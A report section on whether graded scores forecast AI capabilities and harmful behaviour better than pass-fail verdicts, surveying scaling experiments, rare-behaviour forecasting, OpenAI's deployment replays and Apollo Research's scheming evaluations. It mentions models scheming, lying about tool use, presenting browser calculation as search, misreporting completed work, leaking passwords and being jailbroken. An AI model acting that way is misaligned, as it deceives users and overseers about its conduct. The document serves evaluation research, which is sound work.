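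The same update shows how a floor effect could arise. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. If METR had recorded only "useful" or "not useful", every model would have scored zero, and the scores would not have shown which came closest.

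Safety evaluators can measure dangerous abilities such as hacking with a ladder of tasks ranked by how long they take humans. A ladder for a model's willingness to do harm would be harder to build, because the time a task takes a human doesn't show how likely a model is to comply with a harmful request.

### What pass-fail items leave out

None of these methods can recover how bad a failure was. Two models that fail the same prompts equally often get the same failure rate and the same θ, even if one gives vague hints and the other gives working instructions. Taking more samples doesn't change this. Spagliardi and colleagues turned graded judgements into safe-or-unsafe labels before fitting their model, and acknowledged "discarding information about severity and uncertainty".

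Pass-fail scoring hides near misses in the same way. An agent that searches for a password without finding it still passes, just like one that never looked. A stricter cut-off loses different information. Stewart and colleagues had ratings from two judges on a five-point scale, and counted a response as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score. That rule keeps near misses out of the passes, but it puts a response with one slightly lower rating in the same category as full compliance.

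Models that pass every item also remain tied. In the formula, a higher θ always makes a perfect record more likely, so the best estimate is infinite. Researchers get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely, but every model with a perfect record still gets the same θ.

Item response theory can handle graded labels through a graded-response model, which gives each item a separate difficulty for each step on the severity scale. Stewart and colleagues decided against this approach because they would have had to estimate the extra difficulties from the same 81 models, with few responses at some grades. They chose the binary version for its simplicity, and note that a different cut-off might reveal distinctions that theirs discards.

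## Do graded scores forecast AI capabilities better?

Researchers have run controlled experiments to test whether graded scores forecast capabilities, such as answering science questions or writing code, better than plain accuracy does. The results may not hold for forecasts of harmful behaviour. Most of the experiments also use small models, because a fair test needs many models that differ in one known way, and training hundreds of large ones would cost too much.

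Accuracy, the share of items a model gets right, is already a graded score built from pass-fail labels, as is a harmful-response rate. The experiments test whether grading each item, for example by the probability the model gives to the correct answer, improves the forecast further. It often does when models are too weak to get many items right, but accuracy often forecasts as well or better once models get many right.

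### Choosing training data with small models

A developer with several candidate corpora (collections of training text) can train a small model on each, then train the large model on the corpus that gave the best results. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often this method picks the right corpus. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 3 random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data.

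For each pair of corpora, the winner is the one whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher average accuracy. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models' results give the same winner. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and random guessing would get half of them right. Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models gave a decision accuracy of about 80% and used about 2% of the compute (the amount of calculation) that full-size models need.

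The researchers then scored the small models in other ways. For a multiple-choice question, each measure starts from the probability the model gives the text of each possible answer, adjusted for length. The table applies the five measures to one invented question. The model trained on corpus X gives the correct answer a probability of 0.040 and the wrong answers 0.050, 0.020 and 0.010. The model trained on corpus Y gives the correct answer 0.048 and the wrong answers 0.062, 0.020 and 0.010.

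| Measure | Definition | Corpus X | Corpus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | Probability of the correct answer | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Total probability | Sum over all the listed answers | 0.120 | 0.140 |
| Normalised probability | Correct probability divided by total probability | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| MARGIN | Correct answer minus the most likely wrong answer | −0.010 | −0.014 |
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct answer is the most likely, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

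MARGIN did not forecast better than accuracy, although the results from sport suggest that it should have. Apart from length adjustments, accuracy records only whether MARGIN is above zero, just as a win records only whether the point differential is above zero. Correct probability and total probability, which are more like points scored than point differential, improved decisions at small sizes on five of the ten multiple-choice benchmarks. MARGIN and normalised probability mostly rose and fell with accuracy and gave no comparable gain.

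The gain was largest on two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, where using correct probability raised decision accuracy from a trivial level to about 80%. Small models hardly ever write a working program, so they score close to zero whatever corpus they were trained on, but the probability they assign to a known correct program still varies with the corpus.

Two maths benchmarks showed no such benefit. When Magnusson and colleagues chose the winners among the large models by accuracy, decision accuracy stayed near chance with every measure of the small models. It passed 80% only when they used correct probability for both the small and the large models. So the small models' probabilities forecast the large models' probabilities, but not which large models would solve more problems. The large models were probably too weak at maths for their accuracy to rank the corpora reliably.

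The advantage of probabilities also depended on how close the small experiment was to the full-size one in compute. Over the last tenfold increase in compute before the target, accuracy and MARGIN tended to overtake correct probability and total probability, and the decision accuracy of the two probability measures sometimes fell.

### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a way to tell in advance which benchmarks will support good decisions. For a set of models of similar size,

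signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score.

Noise describes how much one model's score wobbles from one checkpoint to the next, a checkpoint being a copy of the model saved during training:

noise = standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints / average score.

In one comparison, MMLU (a collection of exam questions) and CommonsenseQA had almost the same signal, 0.054 and 0.056. The noise was 0.004 for MMLU and 0.010 for CommonsenseQA, so their signal-to-noise ratios were about 14 and 6. Across benchmarks, neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79.

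They then replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, bits per byte. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. If a model gives a five-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, it scores 10/5, or 2 bits per byte, and lower is better. They reported that, when models of 150 million parameters were used to predict results for models of 1 billion, the change improved decision accuracy on 90.0% of benchmarks. The published results for the 30 benchmarks show that decision accuracy rose on 25, stayed the same on 2 and fell on 3, so the 90.0% counts the two ties as improvements. The change also reduced the error of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small models to forecast a larger one, on 73.3% of benchmarks.

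| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, accuracy | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, accuracy | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (coding) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
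| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 3.6 | 2.5 | 64.7% | 55.0% |

The continuous measure helped most with coding and maths, which small models can barely do, and added nothing on ARC Easy, where accuracy already worked well. A higher ratio doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio rose almost eightfold but decision accuracy fell slightly.

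These results favour continuous scores less than they seem to, because the target changed along with the measure. *Signal and Noise* compared how well small models' accuracy predicts large models' accuracy with how well small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte. Forecasting whether a large model will solve maths problems still requires predicting solutions from bits per byte, and DataDecide's maths results show that this step can fail. On the two coding benchmarks, DataDecide kept accuracy as the target and reached about 80%, while *Signal and Noise* reported over 95% using bits per byte as both predictor and target.

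The scaling-law comparison has a similar weakness, because it compares the relative error in bits per byte with the relative error in accuracy. One set of forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model missed its accuracy on a maths benchmark by 1.1 percentage points. That counts as a 15% error because the model solved only about 7% of the problems.

Researchers can also reduce noise without changing the measure. Heineman and colleagues averaged each model's score over its last five checkpoints. They used 60-million-parameter models as the guide and combined the scores from all 30 benchmarks. Averaging raised decision accuracy from 62% to 77% when models were scored by plain accuracy, but only from 69% to 71% when they were scored by bits per byte, so plain accuracy moved ahead. On single benchmarks, averaging changed decision accuracy by no more than about 2 points.

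*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) also found that small models' results predict large models' results better when the small models are trained at a much lower learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was below 0.75 at standard rates but rose above 0.92 for all three small models tested when the rates were much lower. The improvement held for nearly every way of scoring the models.

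### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Researchers had long been able to forecast a model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next, from the compute used in training. Forecasts of accuracy on particular benchmarks were much worse. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the steps that turn a probability into a mark for a multiple-choice question:

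1. Start with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed answers.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, or calculate a Brier score from all the shares.

The Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability given to each answer and its ideal value (1 for the correct answer, 0 for the others). Researchers had proposed this continuous score as a smoother alternative to accuracy.

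For each question, the researchers measured how closely the score at each step correlated with training compute across models of the same family. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Converting the score to a probability did not change rank correlations, because it leaves the order of the models unchanged. Dividing by the total probability of the listed answers cut the proportion to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score had little further effect, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The steps ranked in the same order for most of the five model families and twelve benchmarks in the study.

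Much of the loss on ARC Challenge therefore happened before any cut-off, in a step between two continuous numbers that brings in the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a share of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but gets it wrong if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6. The Brier score is 0.48 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, so it also depends on how the wrong answers divide the remainder. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this division varies a great deal as models grow. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel the variation, because a shift between two wrong answers matters only when one of them is close to beating the correct one.

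This probably explains the pattern in DataDecide. MARGIN and normalised probability are continuous, but they behave much like accuracy because they take the wrong answers into account. Correct probability leaves the wrong answers out, which may also explain why it predicts less well than they do near the target size, since what a capable model gets right depends partly on the probabilities it gives to wrong answers.

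The log-likelihood of the correct answer follows compute well, but it isn't enough to forecast a model's accuracy. That also requires predicting the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers, and the log-likelihood of the correct answer carries little information about those.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and researchers disagree about whether the jumps are real. Some think a model needs to reach a certain size before it can learn certain skills. Others, including Schaeffer in earlier work, argue that many jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task counts as correct only if all 20 symbols of the answer are right. A model that gets each symbol right 90% of the time, independently, completes 12% of tasks, and one that gets each right 99% of the time completes 82%. A 9-point improvement in accuracy per symbol therefore raises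 the score by 70 points. If all jumps came from the scoring, a continuous score would make them predictable.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some jumps in capability remain when models are scored continuously. The researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results had two peaks, because some models generalised well to the longer sums while others of the same size, trained on the same kind of data, largely failed. The two peaks remained when the researchers replaced exact matches with a continuous error, the loss on the worst symbol of each answer.

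A similar split appeared in a language model with 500 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues reset its last layers to random values 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, some versions scored near 0% because they hadn't relearned the answer format, and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The distribution of losses also had two peaks, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Every version of a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached roughly the guessing level or better.

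This evidence partly supports both sides of the dispute. Performance does jump within a single series of models, but the chance that a model lands in the successful group rises gradually with size. A forecaster needs to estimate both that chance and how well successful models perform. One training run per size isn't enough to estimate the chance, however finely the score is graded.

The study also gives a reason to keep the continuous score. In some settings, loss separated groups of models that accuracy had merged, especially weak models whose accuracy was close to zero. Using loss did not make the results any smoother.

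### Forecasting accuracy directly

The usual way to forecast a large model's accuracy has two stages. Researchers predict a continuous measure, such as the loss on correct answers, from training compute, and then convert it into accuracy with a second formula. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the continuous measure. Their formula is

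−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are numbers fitted separately to each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, they first rescale Q so that guessing counts as 0.

The formula gives an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.2 and accuracy is 8% at a given level of compute, successive tenfold increases in compute raise accuracy to 20%, 37%, 53% and 67%. The researchers ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller ones and forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the true value. In a direct comparison with two two-stage methods, which predict the loss first and then accuracy from the loss, the formula's average error was 2.0% of the true value, against 6.4% and 6.7% for the others.

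Krajewski and colleagues found that the loss itself tracked accuracy closely, with a fitted curve explaining over 95% of the variation. They blame the extra stage, since any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy and grows.

DataDecide had found the opposite. Its standard two-stage formula missed by 6.5% on average, while formulas that predicted accuracy directly from compute missed by about 43%. But those direct formulas had seven adjustable numbers instead of two, and Magnusson and colleagues fitted them to models as small as 4 million parameters, many of which probably scored no better than chance. Krajewski and colleagues excluded every run scoring less than 5 percentage points above chance. Either difference could explain the gap, and both suggest that accuracy becomes predictable only after models have begun to succeed at the task.

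The direct formula also applies to only one mixture of training data at a time. When the researchers trained models on general web text alone, the models stayed at chance on code and maths. The formula covers only the first phase of training, and later training to follow instructions can change a model's accuracy.

### What a useful score has to measure

The text being scored can matter more than whether the score is continuous. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) measured a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on benchmarks' reference answers. When the answers resembled ordinary training text, the loss improved smoothly during training. When they didn't, the loss was at least as noisy as accuracy. Even stock phrases such as "Final Answer:" made the loss less useful, because they rarely occur in training text.

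One method scores a small model on a worked solution written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to the words that the stronger model was most confident about. Scored this way, models with fewer than 100 million parameters ranked DataDecide's corpora with 80.8% decision accuracy, averaged over two benchmarks. The method also gave the best average forecasts of how 13- and 32-billion-parameter models would perform, based on a 1-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's accuracy was among the worst predictors.

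The same score failed to rank models from different families reliably. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used it to rank 18 finished reasoning models from six families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks. Its average rank correlation with the models' true accuracy was 0.33, and ordinary loss on web text did about as badly at 0.36. Models from different families differ in much more than their training corpus, and all those differences affect a measure of how well they predict text.

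Patel and colleagues built 80 alternative measures from the models' word-by-word predictions on expert solutions. The best single measure, chosen on four benchmarks and tested on the other two, averaged 0.54, and a weighted combination of all 80 reached 0.81. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the models used to choose the measures were also among those ranked. The single measure that most often performed best uses yes-or-no labels for whether the model's first choice for the next word (or part of a word) matches the expert's, with more weight on rare words. Each solution supplies up to 1,000 of these labels, so their total is finely graded.

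A score therefore doesn't need to be continuous to forecast well, and many continuous scores forecast badly. Useful continuous scores vary between models that accuracy can't separate, and they vary for the same reasons as the result being forecast. When models are close to chance, the probability of a correct answer often meets both conditions, if the answer resembles text the model could plausibly write. When models are succeeding at the task, accuracy on enough items usually forecasts well too, and it is the quantity the forecaster wants to know.

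## Do graded scores forecast harmful behaviour better?

Harmful responses from released models are usually rare, so forecasting harm is often like testing a small model on hard coding problems. Almost every item gets the same label, so counting failures provides little information. In the capability experiments, the probability of a correct answer helped most in that situation, so the probability of a harmful answer might help too.

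Most of the evidence comes from three studies, and none settles the question. Two compare one graded score with another. The third applies both cut-offs and graded scores to the same models, but evaluates them by different standards. No published study appears to directly compare how well a pass-fail verdict and the score behind it predict later harm.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts before users send it millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast the most dangerous prompt in the larger set from the smaller one. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

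ψ = −log(−log p).

The score ψ (psi) rises with p. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points lie close to a straight line for many distributions. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts.

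If the top 1-in-100 prompt has a p of 0.0001 and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has a p of 0.001, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is three-quarters of its value. A straight line in ψ means −log p falls to three-quarters again with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Prompt | −log p | ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
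| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |

The worst of 100,000 prompts therefore has a forecast 2% chance of producing a harmful response each time someone sends it. If the line holds for the whole top 1% of prompts, sending each of the 100,000 prompts once would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

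A test that sampled each of the original 1,000 prompts once would probably show none of this. It would record no failures at least nine times in ten, giving the developer a pass and a harmful-response rate of 0%. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 300 in 100,000 requests.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (about 250) for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the ψ scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe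 the same forecasts, those outside the factor-of-ten range missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The straight-line forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The bell curve also uses graded scores, so these results show that one use of graded scores beats another. They don't show how accurate forecasts from the verdict alone would have been, and those might have been harder to beat than the bell curve. In a second experiment, the researchers forecast what share of prompts had a p above some limit, in cases where fewer than 1 in m test prompts did, where m is the size of the test. With 1,000 test prompts, the straight-line forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the bell-curve forecasts by a factor of about 11,000. But the true share in those cases had to be below 1 in 1,000, and a set of 100,000 prompts can't show a share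 between zero and 1 in 100,000. Someone who knew only that the test was clean, and always guessed 1 in 10,000, would have been off by a factor of ten at most for every non-zero share.

The models were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which date from 2024 and are several generations old. In most of the experiments, p was the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful text, which is easy to calculate but ignores other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and checked them for a key term. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would have a p above 0.5. Always guessing the more common outcome might have come close to that 75%, depending on how often the worst prompt's p was above 0.5.

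### Prompts that the test leaves out

All the requests for a given substance came from the same source, so the larger set differed from the test only in size. Requests from real users vary more. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the straight-line method to real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Here p was the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The line under-predicted the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the prediction was too low by a factor of about 60.

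Jones and colleagues trace the errors to three causes, including chance in the test's top scores. The method treats the highest-scoring of 1,000 prompts as a 1-in-1,000 prompt, but sometimes it is much rarer. On average, this makes the line too steep and the forecast too high, which may be why their forecasts were more often too high than too low. Another cause, a tail that isn't straight in ψ, can push the forecast either way.

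The last cause, and the most worrying for a safety test, is that some kinds of prompt are too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, 0.32% of prompts were especially effective at making a model reveal a password. A test of 44 prompts misses them about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 almost always includes at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low.

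Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until the line fits. On the WildChat prompts, the mildest version of their training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 3. Without a safeguard, however, the same kind of training could make the model more predictable by making it behave worse. In one run on the password task, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from 0.11 to over 0.5.

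Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much can be missed by testing only one response per prompt. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, first taking each model's most likely response, then sampling 10,000 responses to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
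|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When each model gave one response per request, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 5 requests and Phi-4 on 3, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 responses per request, Llama failed at least once on nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, October 2026) also found that a response that looks safe can have nearby high-risk alternatives.

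Angell and colleagues tested whether the probabilities could forecast risk on new requests. They rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the rewording sometimes changed the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. They used 30% of the rewrites to forecast how likely the worst of the other 70% was to exceed various levels of p, and the forecasts were close. But the test was easy, because the random split left nearly every "unseen" request with several close paraphrases in the measured set, and the new set was little more than twice the size of the measured one.

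### Replaying real conversations

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark results alone don't reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world. OpenAI can check this better than most, because it can compare test results with what its models later tell ChatGPT users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made this comparison in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

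The researchers take recent conversations with the old model, remove its last response, and have the new model write another. A third model then labels the new response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The share of responses with each label is the forecast rate for the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same labels to real conversations and compare the rates.

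Their main comparison was with hard prompts, which OpenAI picks from past conversations because they made earlier models misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, the company currently uses these prompts to help decide whether to launch a model. They cover nine of the 20 categories. Across three changes of model, the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

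The replays predicted better than the hard prompts mostly because they used representative conversations instead of unusually difficult ones. Grading can't explain the difference, since both methods produce graded scores. A floor effect explains part of the gap. Every model scored 0% unsafe on the hard prompts for extremist content, so the graded scores distinguished the models no better than pass-fail results would have. In real use, the rate of such content went from 0.1 per 100,000 responses to 2.0, then to 0.8 and 4.6. Extremist content accounted for three of the hard prompts' six errors. Without those three cases, the replays were right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10.

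The replays' forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation reflects differences between categories that hardly change from one model to the next. For example, ChatGPT invents facts far more often than it produces extremist content, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the newest of the models, the forecasts for the 20 categories have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates. The previous model's real rates have almost the same correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates, at 0.87.

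Williams and colleagues make the same comparison with a stricter test, and find that the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The replays came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They did better where a forecast matters most, in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They had the smaller error in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

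The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst was off by a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For GPT-5.4, the rate predicted from the replays was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

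OpenAI says that the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million replays would probably miss it, as a small test would. Replays do make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, which can distort both graded scores and pass-fail verdicts when it happens.

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. They ranked five OpenAI models within each category, which removes the easily predicted differences between categories. The WildChat ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the ranking from real use. This is some of the best evidence that a graded score can predict which model will misbehave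 more. The predictions were much weaker for six kinds of agent-related failure, such as misreporting completed work, where the errors were about 37 times larger. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when few people used chatbots as agents.

### A rough test of verdict against score

The figures from Williams and colleagues also allow a rough version of the missing comparison. They give the share of unsafe responses on the hard prompts and the real rates of misbehaviour for four models in nine categories, which makes 27 comparisons between successive models. A forecaster who has the score predicts that real misbehaviour will rise whenever the share of unsafe responses rises. One who has only the pass-fail verdict predicts a change when a model crosses the limit for passing, and otherwise has no basis for a prediction. OpenAI doesn't publish such a limit, so the table shows results for three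 possible ones.

| What the forecaster knows | Comparisons with a predicted change | Direction right |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 24 | 16 |
| Verdict, 2% limit | 6 | 5 |
| Verdict, 5% limit | 8 | 7 |
| Verdict, 10% limit | 5 | 4 |

The score gives more correct predictions than the verdict, but a smaller proportion of its predictions are correct. With the 5% limit, the verdict makes 8 predictions and gets 7 right. The score makes the same 8 predictions and 16 more, but only 9 of those 16 are right, which is hardly better than guessing. A score usually has to change a lot to cross a limit, and here large changes gave more reliable predictions than small ones.

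A forecaster with the score could have noticed this and ignored small changes. Treating every rise as a warning misuses the score, just as reading 5.2% as clearly worse than 4.8% does. The sample is also very small and repeats the same models and categories.

All these rates count yes-or-no labels, so they can't show whether grading the severity of each response would improve the forecast. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) compares severity grades with yes-or-no labels on the same attacks on AI agents. For GPT-4o mini, 48% of attacks succeeded by the yes-or-no measure, but 70% reached level 3 or higher on the severity scale. When the researchers restricted the agent's tools, the yes-or-no rate fell to zero, although one episode in 50 still reached level 4. Grading added nothing for the other three models, because every episode was at level 0. Severity grades can therefore reveal harm that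 yes-or-no labels miss, but nobody has checked whether they also predict harm in use.

### Early-warning tests for scheming

Scheming means that an AI covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, built "precursor" tests of the skills a model would need to scheme, such as reasoning about its own situation and keeping track of what somebody else knows. Developers hoped such tests would give a warning before a model became dangerous. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, so it could check whether the warnings would have worked.

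Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports results for 22 models. Each model took every test 100 times, and its score was the share of runs in which it succeeded. The tests came in easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

The researchers first looked for pairs of cut-offs that would guarantee, for example, that no model below 0.3 on the precursor tests scored above 0.1 on the scheming tests. They tried 100 pairs at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few models that went on to exceed the scheming cut-off, but these pairs were often close to meaningless, such as one that only counted scheming scores above 0.85. When the precursor cut-off was at least as high as the scheming cut-off, many pairs missed such models.

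Linear fits that predicted scheming scores from precursor scores explained little of the variation. The easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were unhelpful or misleading because many models scored zero. A hard version often depended on a single unexpected insight, such as noticing that a filter was altering the model's own output, and even very capable models didn't check for this. On the hard versions, scheming scores were often higher than precursor scores, so the warning would have come too late.

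Of the studies, this one comes closest to testing pass-fail verdicts and graded scores on the same models. It can't show which did better, because Apollo Research judged the cut-offs by their missed warnings and the fitted lines by how much variation they explained. Both did badly, most likely because the precursor tests measured the wrong thing. A well-placed cut-off should have found any sudden step in the relationship, and a line should have found a steady trend.

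Results on the scheming tests were hard to predict because the tests did not separate a model's ability to scheme from its willingness to scheme. General capability correlated at 0.82 with the precursor scores but only 0.41 with the scheming scores. With 22 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so the 0.41 could be due to chance. Apollo Research recommends testing for the dangerous behaviour directly where possible, and hopes other evaluators will check their own past tests in the same way.

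### How many models a fair test needs

A direct comparison would need far more than 22 models. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with later harm. By Cohen's formula, a verdict with its cut-off at the mean would have a correlation of 0.4. To tell these apart, statisticians convert each correlation, r, to z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The number of models needed is then approximately

N = 3 + (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − s) / (z₁ − z₂)².

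The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both correlations come from the same models and involve the same later behaviour, so chance tends to push them in the same direction, and the term s adjusts for this. If the score and the verdict have a correlation of 0.8, s is about 0.76. The two z values differ by 0.126, so N is about 240.

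With 22 models, a study would have only about a 12% chance of detecting the difference, so finding no advantage for the score would be very weak evidence that none exists. The difference would be easier to detect with a cut-off far from the mean, because the verdict then loses more predictive power. With the cut-off 2 standard deviations from the mean, the verdict's correlation falls to 0.18, and about 80 models would be enough.

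Even these numbers hold only if each model is a separate piece of evidence. Models from one developer share training data and safety methods, so 240 of them would carry less information than 240 unrelated cases. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how misleading a small group of models can be. They compared models' scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, with how well the same models recognised harmless behaviour in transcripts. Across seven models the rank correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models it was +0.02. A quarter of the groups of seven they drew at random from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Removing one developer's models from the full set gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

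A group of this size can still reveal very strong relationships. Wang and colleagues found that models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after they adjusted for general knowledge, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this shows that one test can predict a similar one. The researchers estimate that a panel of about this size can reliably detect only correlations of around 0.62 or more, and the difference between how well a score and its pass-fail verdict predict behaviour will rarely be that large.

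### Designing a back-test

Researchers can get more cases by following many behaviours at once, as Williams and colleagues did. Twelve releases with 20 categories each would give 240 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, but the pairs would not be independent, because a change to one model can shift many categories together. Researchers could also train many small models that differ in known ways, as in the capability experiments, though small models may fail differently from the ones people use.

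A fair back-test should compare forecasts, since a raw score isn't a prediction. For the pass-fail verdict, the forecast could be the average later rate of harm among past models that got the same verdict. For the graded score, it could come from a curve fitted to those past models. The researchers would then apply both forecasts to new models and penalise errors in the same way. Williams and colleagues base the penalty on how improbable each forecast made the actual outcome, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. They also compare against a forecast of no change, which proved the hardest to beat.

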